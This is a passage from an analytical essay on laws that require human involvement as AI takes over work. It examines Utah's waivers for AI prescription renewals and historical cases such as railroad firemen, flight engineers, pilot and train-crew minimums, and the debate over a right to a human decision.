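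| Profession | What can move abroad | Where the local rule still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Advice, diagnosis, first readings of scans | The pharmacy and the insurer |
| Lawyers | Advice, research, contracts, some arbitration | The court |
| Pilots | The airline's registration and hiring | Airspace and airports |
| Engineers | Calculations and drawings | The building permit |

Physicians can lose work to services abroad when patients mainly want information. A patient who only wants a second opinion on a scan may never need a local doctor, but one who needs surgery in their own country will.

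Legal work has a similar split between advice and litigation, but businesses can also take some disputes abroad. California's ban on arbitrators delegating decisions to AI may not stop two companies from agreeing to arbitrate in a more permissive country. Under a 1958 treaty with more than 170 members, courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. A losing party could still argue that an award made by AI violates public policy or isn't an award at all.

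Airline pilots have already fought over flags of convenience. When Norwegian, a low-cost airline, set up a subsidiary in Ireland, American pilots' unions argued that it would use the subsidiary to avoid Norway's labour laws. The US government approved the subsidiary's flights in 2016 because it concluded that its aviation treaty with Europe gave it no grounds to refuse. Removing the pilots entirely would be harder, because under the Chicago Convention of 1944 an aircraft may fly without a pilot over another member country only with that country's special permission. An airline registered in a permissive country would therefore still need permission from every country on its route.

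Engineers' sign-off is the hardest to avoid completely, because a bridge has to be built on site and local officials can block construction without an engineer's seal. But the design can come from anywhere, so how well the rule protects engineers depends on whether officials accept a quick review or, like North Carolina's board, require the engineer to direct the work from the start.

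## How did Utah let AI prescribe without a doctor's approval?

A company can avoid a sign-off rule without going abroad if its own state agrees not to enforce it. Utah agreed to this for Doctronic's prescription renewals in October 2025 and has since made similar agreements with other companies. Medical Economics (2026) described the programme launched in January as a trial in which AI approves some renewals without a physician signing off. The programme is meant to reach that stage, but Doctronic's physicians were still reviewing every case seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

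### A promise not to enforce the law

Utah still bans practising medicine without a licence. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it negotiate regulatory waivers with individual companies. The agency that enforces the rule being waived must also sign. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. As long as Doctronic keeps to the agreed procedure, the division promises:

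- not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal
- not to enforce certain telehealth rules against it
- not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, if the physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

These promises bind only the licensing division. Patients can still sue, other state agencies can still act, and either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

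The promise to physicians could weaken their position, because the risk of losing their licence gives them a strong reason not to approve prescriptions they haven't seen, and Utah has removed much of that risk for these renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ for patients that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement.

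A waiver is also much easier to obtain than a change in the law. Doctronic needed the signatures of two officials, whereas repealing the prescribing rule would have required legislators to vote publicly against the medical profession.

Utah had tried the method on less contentious products. In December 2024 it signed an agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers. If the app held conversations that require a therapist's licence, the company had 30 days to correct the problem (Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*). A 2025 agreement covered Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions (JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*).

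### What Doctronic's AI may renew

Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, including asthma inhalers, antidepressants, birth control and blood pressure pills. It excludes controlled substances and injectables. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and a patient may have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

Patients must prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. If the pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the AI must pass the case to a physician licensed in Utah. It must do the same if information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may be having complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI.

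The agreement doesn't set a price for a renewal. Doctronic pays for the identity check, and its proposal to the state lists a video visit with a physician at $39. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the founders, who expect an AI consultation that costs a few dollars today to cost pennies in a few years. A one-minute physician review, at the $2.47 used in earlier examples, would then cost far more than the consultation, and the company would have more to gain from dropping it.

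### Antidepressants, acne and exercises

Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, have agreements for prescription renewals. Legion's covers maintenance psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. Its AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Utah went further in October 2026 by letting Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. The AI assesses the patient's skin and can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It can't treat patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. These limits make serious harm unlikely, but the AI diagnoses the patient and chooses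 the drug, whereas Doctronic's AI only continues a treatment that a clinician chose.

A fifth company, Expect Fitness, may use AI to assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board.

### How the physician's part shrinks

The prescribing pilots move from approval of every prescription to checks on a sample.

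| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Long-term check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

Physicians lose the power to block a prescription before they lose most of the review work. In the second stage they still review every case, but the prescription no longer waits for their approval, and the patient may already have collected the medicine. In the third stage, if Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month, its physicians would review only 500 to 1,000 of them.

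The state has since lengthened Doctronic's first stage. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 renewals within that group, and only with the office's approval. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If the groups match those classes, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance.

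The state's FAQ describes stricter rules for Nolla than Bruce does. According to the FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the company can advance only if they agree with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and the AI misses none of its mandatory stops. The final check is a monthly audit of at least 10 per cent of cases. A severe adverse event would return the service to full physician review. Nolla would therefore still need access to physicians after it stopped using them for every case, so they would keep some value as backup.

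### What 91 and 97 per cent measure

In May 2026 Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician, for example when the patient needed new lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

The agreement rates of 91 and 97 per cent both concern cases in which the AI recommended renewal. Out of every 100, the first physician found 91 appropriate and wanted more information about nine. A second physician then reviewed those nine and approved about six, so the 97 per cent figure includes every case in which at least one physician agreed with the AI.

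The second review could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the 91 cases the first physician had approved. If a second physician had also questioned 9 per cent of those, both would have agreed with the AI in about 83 cases out of 100. State officials told the medical board that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That may well be true. If so, 91 per cent would be a respectable result, but the disagreement among clinicians makes 97 per cent a poor measure of the AI's accuracy.

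The judges were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent review. The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have known about it either.

Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. With 150 recommended renewals, for example, a result of 91 per cent would be consistent with a true rate of about 85 to 95 per cent. Even if none of the 150 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 50. About three months after the launch, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that no disagreement rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

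Legion must meet a much stricter standard. Physicians must agree with its AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Neither of Doctronic's figures would pass. Doctronic's signed agreement makes physician agreement a benchmark but doesn't set a pass mark.

Physicians thought 69 per cent of the AI's escalations were right and the other 31 per cent were overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI approved all the cases it had been overcautious about, its approval rate would rise from 72 to about 81 per cent. The state said it was in no hurry to make that change.

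### The dispute over medical records

Critics also object that Doctronic's AI can renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. The pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has been given, but it doesn't reliably show falling kidney function or a specialist's note that the patient should stop taking the drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats, but argues that the pilot should be compared with how renewals work now. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew prescriptions without patients' records, and Utah pharmacists can issue an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Requiring records could also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 per cent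 of Utah adults by one estimate.

The comparison with pharmacists is the weakest of these. An emergency refill helps a patient who can't reach their doctor in time, whereas Doctronic's renewals are meant to replace some contact with doctors. As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and ask those who declined both for a reason.

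The proposal was stricter about the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Patients taking them would need a physician visit after about 90 days, a physician's review twice a year after that, and current lab results on file. Physicians would therefore have to do more for these patients than approve a finished order. The proposal also weakens the office's argument that the drug list had already excluded most cases in which a full record matters.

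### What the opposition changed

In April, the state medical board called for an immediate halt but didn't get one. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that members had essentially learned that "you don't have a say in it". In its reply to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce suggested that the board had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing its letter outside a public meeting.

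Physicians did win changes to the terms. The office set up a working group with the board. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. These changes improved safety, but the physicians won them by persuasion, since they had no power to block the programme. Refusing to work for Doctronic would have been a weak threat, because the company already had more than 100 physicians in its Utah network.

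The American College of Physicians (2026), whose members include 163,000 internal medicine specialists and students, opposed autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that agreement rates don't show whether the AI misses significant problems or does worse for some groups of patients. The American Medical Association's demands in November 2026, covered earlier, were about liability.

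Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, was more sympathetic to the pilot. In a March 2026 commentary, Mello wrote that Utah's shortage of doctors meant the idea deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But Mello criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation and Doctronic's attempt to disclaim liability. Physicians also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and automatic renewal could reduce those visits.

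The state later acted on two of these criticisms by starting an independent evaluation and revising the liability terms. It also lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

### Who pays for a mistake

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the sort of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims.

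The state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Before enrolling patients, companies must have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI or be able to pay claims themselves. Doctronic must also cover any losses the state suffers because of the company's work under the agreement.

Nolla's contract may protect patients less than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) explicitly preserves the right to sue only for users who are "physically harmed", while Doctronic's contract preserves it for anyone harmed. Nolla's patients may still be able to bring other claims, since the contract leaves in place every law it doesn't expressly waive.

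A physician's name still goes on every prescription, so an injured patient might sue the physician as well as the company. But the company must be able to pay claims, and in Doctronic's case the state has promised not to discipline the physician just for being named. Both protections make it easier to find a physician willing to be named, which should keep the price of the signature low.

### Federal law and H.R. 238

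Federal law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner, and Utah can't waive that requirement. The state seems to give two accounts of who approves a renewal. Under the agreement, Doctronic's AI may "authorize the renewal", which is why the company needed a waiver. According to the FAQ, a physician signs every refill, though only through a protocol. The FAQ's account fits federal law better, but a court might doubt that a physician who never saw a request had issued the prescription.

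The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates AI that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This lets Doctronic operate for now but doesn't permanently exempt it from FDA regulation.

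H.R. 238, the bill in Congress mentioned earlier, would settle who counts as a prescriber by adding some AI to the federal definition of a "practitioner licensed by law". According to the text published by AGORA, an AI would qualify only if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the AI, including through an emergency authorisation.

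Doctronic could argue that it meets the first condition, because a Utah statute allows the waiver. To meet the second, the company would have to go through the FDA, so the bill is stricter in that respect than Utah's current arrangement. But if an AI met both conditions, federal law would no longer require a physician's name on its prescriptions.

Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. An earlier version died in committee without discussion, according to an article on Schweikert's website. Congress has not passed the new one, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

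### Other states

Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have programmes that can waive rules for companies, and Wyoming has created one for AI. Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona. The law firm Hooper Lundy thinks disputes like the one between Utah's medical board and its AI office could arise in other states, because those states have not settled who oversees clinical AI.

ABC News reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills that would license AI medical services. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, supports a licensing system with common standards and thinks Utah has, in effect, already given software a medical licence.

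Utah is considering several permanent arrangements, including a licence for AI after FDA evaluation and a monitored "digital residency". Another option is for the AI to work under a physician's continuing oversight, as nurse practitioners do in many states. Physicians might then collect similar monthly fees, but they would have no oversight to charge for if the AI had a full licence.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California did so with AB 1979, and in August 2025 Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care.

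## Which human-presence rules survived after machines could do the job?

Utah's waivers allow a company to stop asking a physician to approve each prescription. In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that people should have a right to demand AI, and organisations a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms humans. Her proposal would sometimes require companies to drop this kind of physician approval.

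### The case for a duty to automate

Lobel argues that legislators ask how an AI system could fail without asking how often people fail at the same task. A fair comparison of the person and the machine would cover their results, how many people each can serve, how well each explains its decisions, how easily others can trace each one's errors, how fast each improves and who is liable. If the machine does better, a rule that puts a person in charge harms people, even though nobody can identify them. In an earlier example, an AI was right in 990 of 1,000 cases and a human reviewer in 800, so a law that gave the reviewer the decision would cause 190 extra mistakes.

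Requiring human steps can also keep people from benefits the law already gives them. Many US states let people clear old criminal records, but often only if they apply. Lobel cites the law professor Colleen Chien, who wants states to find eligible people and clear their records automatically.

Lobel also wants legislators to treat safety and jobs as separate questions. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a human operator in self-driving trucks. Supporters of the first bill defended it as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Newsom vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024, and Lobel agrees with the first veto on safety grounds. Lobel would deal with job losses through retraining, taxes and social programmes. This might well cost less than paying people to watch machines, but it would replace only the drivers' income, and those living on state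 benefits would lose the leverage of being able to withhold their work.

Some of Lobel's evidence is weaker than the argument. Lobel cites a federal figure that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes, but the underlying study recorded the last failure before each crash, so it doesn't show that a machine would have prevented 94 per cent of them. Lobel's main precedent is a set of aviation rules that let aircraft fly 1,000 feet above one another if they use autopilot. Those aircraft still carry two pilots, so the precedent supports a duty to use the machine, a much smaller step than removing the person.

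### The case for a human decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people refuse a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Tech Policy Press points out that Article 22 sets no standard for judging the quality of a human review.

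Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a general justification for a right to a human decision and didn't find one (*A Right to a Human Decision*, 2020). He considered whether human decisions are more accurate, better reasoned or more individual, whether they give people a better chance to take part and hear reasons, and whether machine decisions cause wider harm to society. Machines often make fewer errors, and human officials often give no reasons either. For example, American police can stop someone in the street, and the Supreme Court can decline a case, without explaining why.

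Huq even doubts that a human decision is more dignified than a machine's. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger assess their failings in a few minutes. In a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq suggests that an "impersonal and non-judgmental" machine might treat the applicant with more dignity. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects privacy, equality and due process.

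Huq cites a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was found only because one conscientious official looked into it. Better calibration would help future applicants, but Taylor needed someone with the authority to correct her file. Software might eventually do that too, though an applicant would have reason to want a check independent of the first system.

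Other scholars disagree about what people gain from a human decision. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that advocates of algorithms usually overlook. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right has "failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity, and wants the law to protect human agency in other ways.

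People may also reject a better machine because they don't trust those who run it. Flint, Michigan, used machine learning to predict which homes had dangerous water pipes. Officials had earlier assured residents that their water was safe, and in 2018 the city dropped the tool under pressure from those residents. The share of digs that found dangerous pipes then fell from about 70 per cent to about 15 per cent.

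This debate is mostly about the people affected by decisions. Even if Huq is right that they have no general claim to a human decision, a rule requiring one could still keep officials in place who can refuse, as the prosecutors in the Adams case did.

### Firemen and flight engineers

Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the boiler. Diesel locomotives did not, but a 1937 agreement between American railroads and unions kept firemen on most of them. Several states also had full-crew laws, which set a minimum number of workers for each train. Unions said the fireman was a second lookout and could take over if the engineer collapsed. Railroads called keeping firemen on diesels featherbedding, or paying for unnecessary work.

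In August 1963 Congress ordered arbitration to prevent a national rail strike. That November the arbitrators let railroads abolish about 90 per cent of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards. Firemen with at least ten years' service could keep their jobs until they retired or left. Those with two to ten years could stay until the railroad offered them a comparable job, and newer workers received severance pay. Roughly 18,000 jobs disappeared in the two years the ruling was in force. The unions kept fighting until 1972, when they agreed to let most of the remaining jobs end as people left.

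The award did not override state full-crew laws, so railroads campaigned against them one at a time. In November 1964, about three in five California voters approved a ballot measure repealing the state's law, and Washington's voters repealed theirs in 1966. These workers had strong unions and legal protection, but other citizens, who paid for the extra crew through freight rates, could vote to repeal the law.

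The airline flight engineer, who monitored engines and fuel from a third seat in the cockpit, disappeared with less conflict. US regulators required one on airliners above 80,000 pounds until the mid-1960s, when they began to judge each aircraft by how much work it gave the crew. The pilots' union still wanted three people in the cockpits of new jets and threatened a national stoppage in 1981. In July of that year, a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two pilots could safely fly the coming generation of airliners and that safety did not justify a third crew member. The task force could draw on years of accident records from smaller jets that already flew with two.

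The union accepted the result. New airliners needed two people in the cockpit instead of three, but airlines kept flight engineers on older planes until they retired those planes, which took decades. Many American flight engineers were also junior pilots waiting to become co-pilots, so they had another job to move into. The slow change probably made the result easier to accept, but it protected only people already in the job, not those who would have been hired later.

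### Could one pilot fly while the other sleeps?

Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly part of the cruise while the other sleeps, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, had researchers test whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of simulator experiments.

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In each crew, one pilot left the cockpit, and the other had to deal with a sick passenger in one scenario and the failure of two hydraulic systems in another. One of the remaining pilots accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, but noticed a warning and switched it back on. Another chose to divert to a closed airport and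 realised the mistake only while briefing the returning colleague.

The returning pilot was supposed to wait 15 minutes before helping, as someone who had just woken up would need to. Five of the nine didn't fully comply in one scenario, and six didn't in the other. Several pilots said the wait was unrealistic in an emergency. Nine crews are too few for statistical conclusions. In every run, one pilot had left the cockpit, so the experiment can't show how often two pilots would have made the same mistakes.

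The project's overall conclusion, in Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, was that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Several problems had no adequate solution:

- A simulation study suggested that a fellow pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. Available sensors were less accurate, especially when the incapacity was subtle.
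- Nobody was there to check the lone pilot's decisions.
- Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes.
- Healthy pilots need a toilet break about every two hours, but the period alone could last two and a half.

The study didn't find that flying with one pilot awake is less safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems meant to support a lone pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. The rule survived because the burden of proof was on the companies that wanted to change it.

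The study also expected little economic benefit unless regulators extended the hours pilots may work. Dubois reports in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that a lack of regulatory support may keep advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly at the research stage for some years.

Pilots' unions had opposed the change throughout. The European Cockpit Association warned that commercial pressure could distort aircraft certification, and said this had happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its president, Tanja Harter, defended "four eyes, two brains", according to Niles in *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. But the project's consultation group included both unions and manufacturers, and the technical gaps would have been a reason to wait even without union pressure.

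EASA now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology, such as systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, and to use it first on flights with two pilots. Those flights will produce the safety record that is missing today, which could help justify removing the second pilot. Physicians' reviews in Utah similarly provide evidence for prescribing without a physician's review.

### Two people on American freight trains

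American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives the train, while the conductor manages the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems such as mechanical faults. In 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and its tank cars of crude oil exploded, killing 47 people. US regulators then began considering a two-person minimum.

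The Federal Railroad Administration's position on two-person train crews changed with the presidential administration. The agency proposed a two-person rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reports that the agency's head at the time cited an industry-commissioned study with much the same conclusion. A court struck down the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency adopted a two-person rule in 2024.

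The 2024 rule reversed the burden of proof. A large railroad that wants to run a train with one person must now submit a risk assessment and convince the agency that this would be "as safe or safer" than using two. Smaller railroads can continue established one-person operations, or start new ones without hazardous materials, if they notify the agency and follow certain safety procedures. First Coast Railroad has asked for approval to use one-person crews, and the agency requested comments on its application in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

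Railroads and their trade groups challenged the two-person crew rule in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, and lost by two votes to one in the Eleventh Circuit in August 2026. The majority accepted several of the agency's reasons for caution: some trains are now nearly three miles long, the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022, and a lone engineer has nobody on board to help in a medical emergency. But the judges only had to decide whether the agency had acted reasonably, which doesn't require "gold-standard quantitative data", and they did not find that two-person crews had been proved safer. The National Taxpayers Union, which supported the railroads, says no substantial data show a need for the rule.

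More than 98.5 per cent of about 13,500 public comments supported the proposed rule on train crews. That is good evidence of organised support, but the commenters aren't a representative sample of the public.

Rail unions now want Congress to write the two-person crew requirement into law. SMART-TD, which represents train crews, argues that only a statute would give lasting protection, since an agency can reverse its own rule. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, also wants the law to specify a certified engineer and a certified conductor. Otherwise, a railroad could meet the requirement with a cheaper second person.

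In May 2026 a Republican-led House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the two-person requirement to a transport bill. The vote does not make it law. President Trump had endorsed the requirement while seeking union support for the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* reports that railroads say the whole package of safety measures would cost them billions and raise consumer prices.

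Supporters of a two-person crew minimum have also drawn on public anger about the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which released toxic chemicals. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that both of Ohio's senators sponsored the rail safety bill. Fear after an accident can strengthen a staffing rule even when the accident is weak evidence for it. The East Palestine train had three people on board, so a minimum of two wouldn't have prevented the derailment.

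### Drivers in New York

New York requires a driver to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel while the car is moving, and companies testing automated cars there have had to put a licensed person behind the wheel. In August 2025 New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars under those rules. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside the city, but withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and transport unions had campaigned against it.

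Of the surviving rules, New York's best fits the description of a human-presence rule that stayed in force after the human was no longer needed. Waymo already carries passengers without drivers in other states, and its published comparisons show far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. New York's roads and weather may be harder, but legislators could allow a limited trial to find out.

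Existing law also favored New York's drivers. Hochul needed legislators to vote for a change, so opponents only had to block it. In California, the truckers' supporters wanted a new law, and a single veto defeated them each time.

### Automated decisions and insurance denials

Britain inherited the EU's Article 22 and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes to automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can make most significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. They must tell the person, let them challenge the result and have a human step in if asked. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

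Britain has therefore moved human involvement from before the decision to after it, and only for people who complain. As with Colorado's reviews for rejected job candidates, most cases may never reach a person. Huq argues that the dispute over human decisions is better understood as a dispute about when a person gets involved, and under Britain's law much of the work left for people can depend on that timing.

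The EU may loosen its own rule, Article 22. In 2023 its highest court read the article broadly, ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to list when automated decisions are allowed. The change would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and national governments were still considering the proposal in 2026, so the existing article remained in force.

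American states are adding human review requirements in health insurance. Four more states passed new laws or broad restrictions between a law firm's April survey and July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). Georgia's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets insurers use AI in coverage decisions. But a qualified person must review the case, with a clinical peer involved, before AI may issue a denial, and AI may not override that peer's judgement. Georgia does not require insurers to tell patients or doctors that they used AI.

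Georgia's law, like the Texas law, requires a person only for denials, which avoids much of the cost of reviewing every claim. The public also sympathizes with the patients such laws protect, since nearly everyone can imagine an insurer refusing to pay for their treatment. But the laws will achieve little if insurers can comply by having people sign denials as quickly as Cigna's doctors did.

### What separated the survivors from the casualties?

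These cases are a small sample, chosen because people fought over them publicly. The sample leaves out rules that disappeared without a dispute and rules that nobody has thought to challenge. The comparison can suggest explanations but can't show how much each factor matters.

| Rule | Main defenders | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen on US diesel locomotives | Rail unions | Diesels had no boiler to tend | Mostly removed after 1963 |
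| California's full-crew law | Rail unions | Disputed need for extra crew | Repealed by voters in 1964 |
| Flight engineers on new US airliners | Pilots' union | Good record with two pilots | Removed after 1981 |
| Two pilots on European airliners | Pilots' unions | Equal safety with one not shown | Kept |
| Two people on US freight trains | Rail unions and the Trump administration | Little conclusive data | Kept, with exemptions |
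| Human drivers in New York | Taxi drivers and unions | Good robotaxi record elsewhere | Kept |
| Limits on automated decisions in Britain | Privacy campaigners | Disputed benefits of human review | Loosened in 2026 |
| Human review of US insurance denials | Doctors and patients | Past rubber-stamping | Spreading |

Organised defenders alone don't explain which rules survived. Rail unions were powerful in 1963 and lost, but they won in 2026 with far fewer members. The argument had changed by then, because a diesel engine had no boiler to tend, whereas a conductor on a three-mile train still has work that nobody else on board can do.

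The safety record seems to have mattered more in aviation. In 1981 airlines could point to years of flights with two pilots. Manufacturers had no similar record of large airliners flying with one pilot in 2025, and they withheld some information that might have helped their case. If EASA's smart cockpits work well for a decade, pilots will have to defend the two-person rule against much better evidence.

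Most of the surviving rules cover jobs that machines can't yet fully do, such as those of the second pilot and the conductor, so they don't show whether a rule would last once machines could. New York's driver rule comes closer to showing this, and organised opposition to changing it has kept it in place so far. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes that law can keep people necessary, but it is one state over a short period, and its residents can see robotaxis operating elsewhere.

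Companies fight a rule harder when it costs them more. Most American freight trains already run with two people, so the federal rule mainly stops railroads from making future savings. Firemen, by contrast, were a daily expense for railroads. A rule can therefore look secure while the technology is immature, then become much more expensive to keep once a company could replace the person.

Competition from trucks could revive the dispute over train crew size. In the 1960s, railroads were losing freight to trucks, which helped them argue that they couldn't afford unnecessary crew. Trucks still need drivers today, but if driverless trucks become common while freight trains must still carry two people, railroads will lose some customers and be able to make the same argument again.

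## Can the law protect people who have lost the power to defend it?

Train conductors and airline pilots have kept their legal protection while still doing some work that machines can't. If machines take over that work too, these people will have to defend the rule with whatever influence the rule itself gives them. This makes the defence circular. The objection runs as follows:

1. A law that makes people needed gives them influence.
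2. The law lasts only while those people have enough influence to defend it.
3. Once machines can do the work, the law is their only source of influence.
4. So nothing independent holds the law up, and a blow to either the law or their influence weakens both.

This shows that the arrangement is fragile, but it could still last. People accept paper money because they expect others to, which is also circular, yet a currency can last for centuries. But almost everyone loses when a currency fails, while whoever pays for a required signature always gains by ending the requirement.

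Suppose AI has taken all of physicians' work except approving a million prescription renewals a year, for which they earn $2.5 million. They could spend at most that much each year defending the rule that requires their approval, and spending it all would leave them nothing to live on. A company that would save the same amount by ending the rule could match their spending out of its other profits. Physicians who still had plenty of other work could spend more on defending the rule, but they would have less reason to do so.

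### Promises made under pressure

In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the distinction between de jure and de facto power to explain why some groups stay dominant after losing their legal privileges. They model a society of landowners and workers in which both kinds of power determine whether workers can sell their labour freely. Democracy gives the workers more de jure power, but the landowners can respond by investing in de facto power, such as lobbying or paramilitary forces, which may offset some or all of their loss.

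Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to solve a commitment problem, which is that people may break a promise made under pressure once the pressure ends. Workers who can threaten a revolt this year may be unable to next year, so they have reason to doubt that an offer of higher wages will last. The vote is a more credible concession because it gives them some power in later years too.

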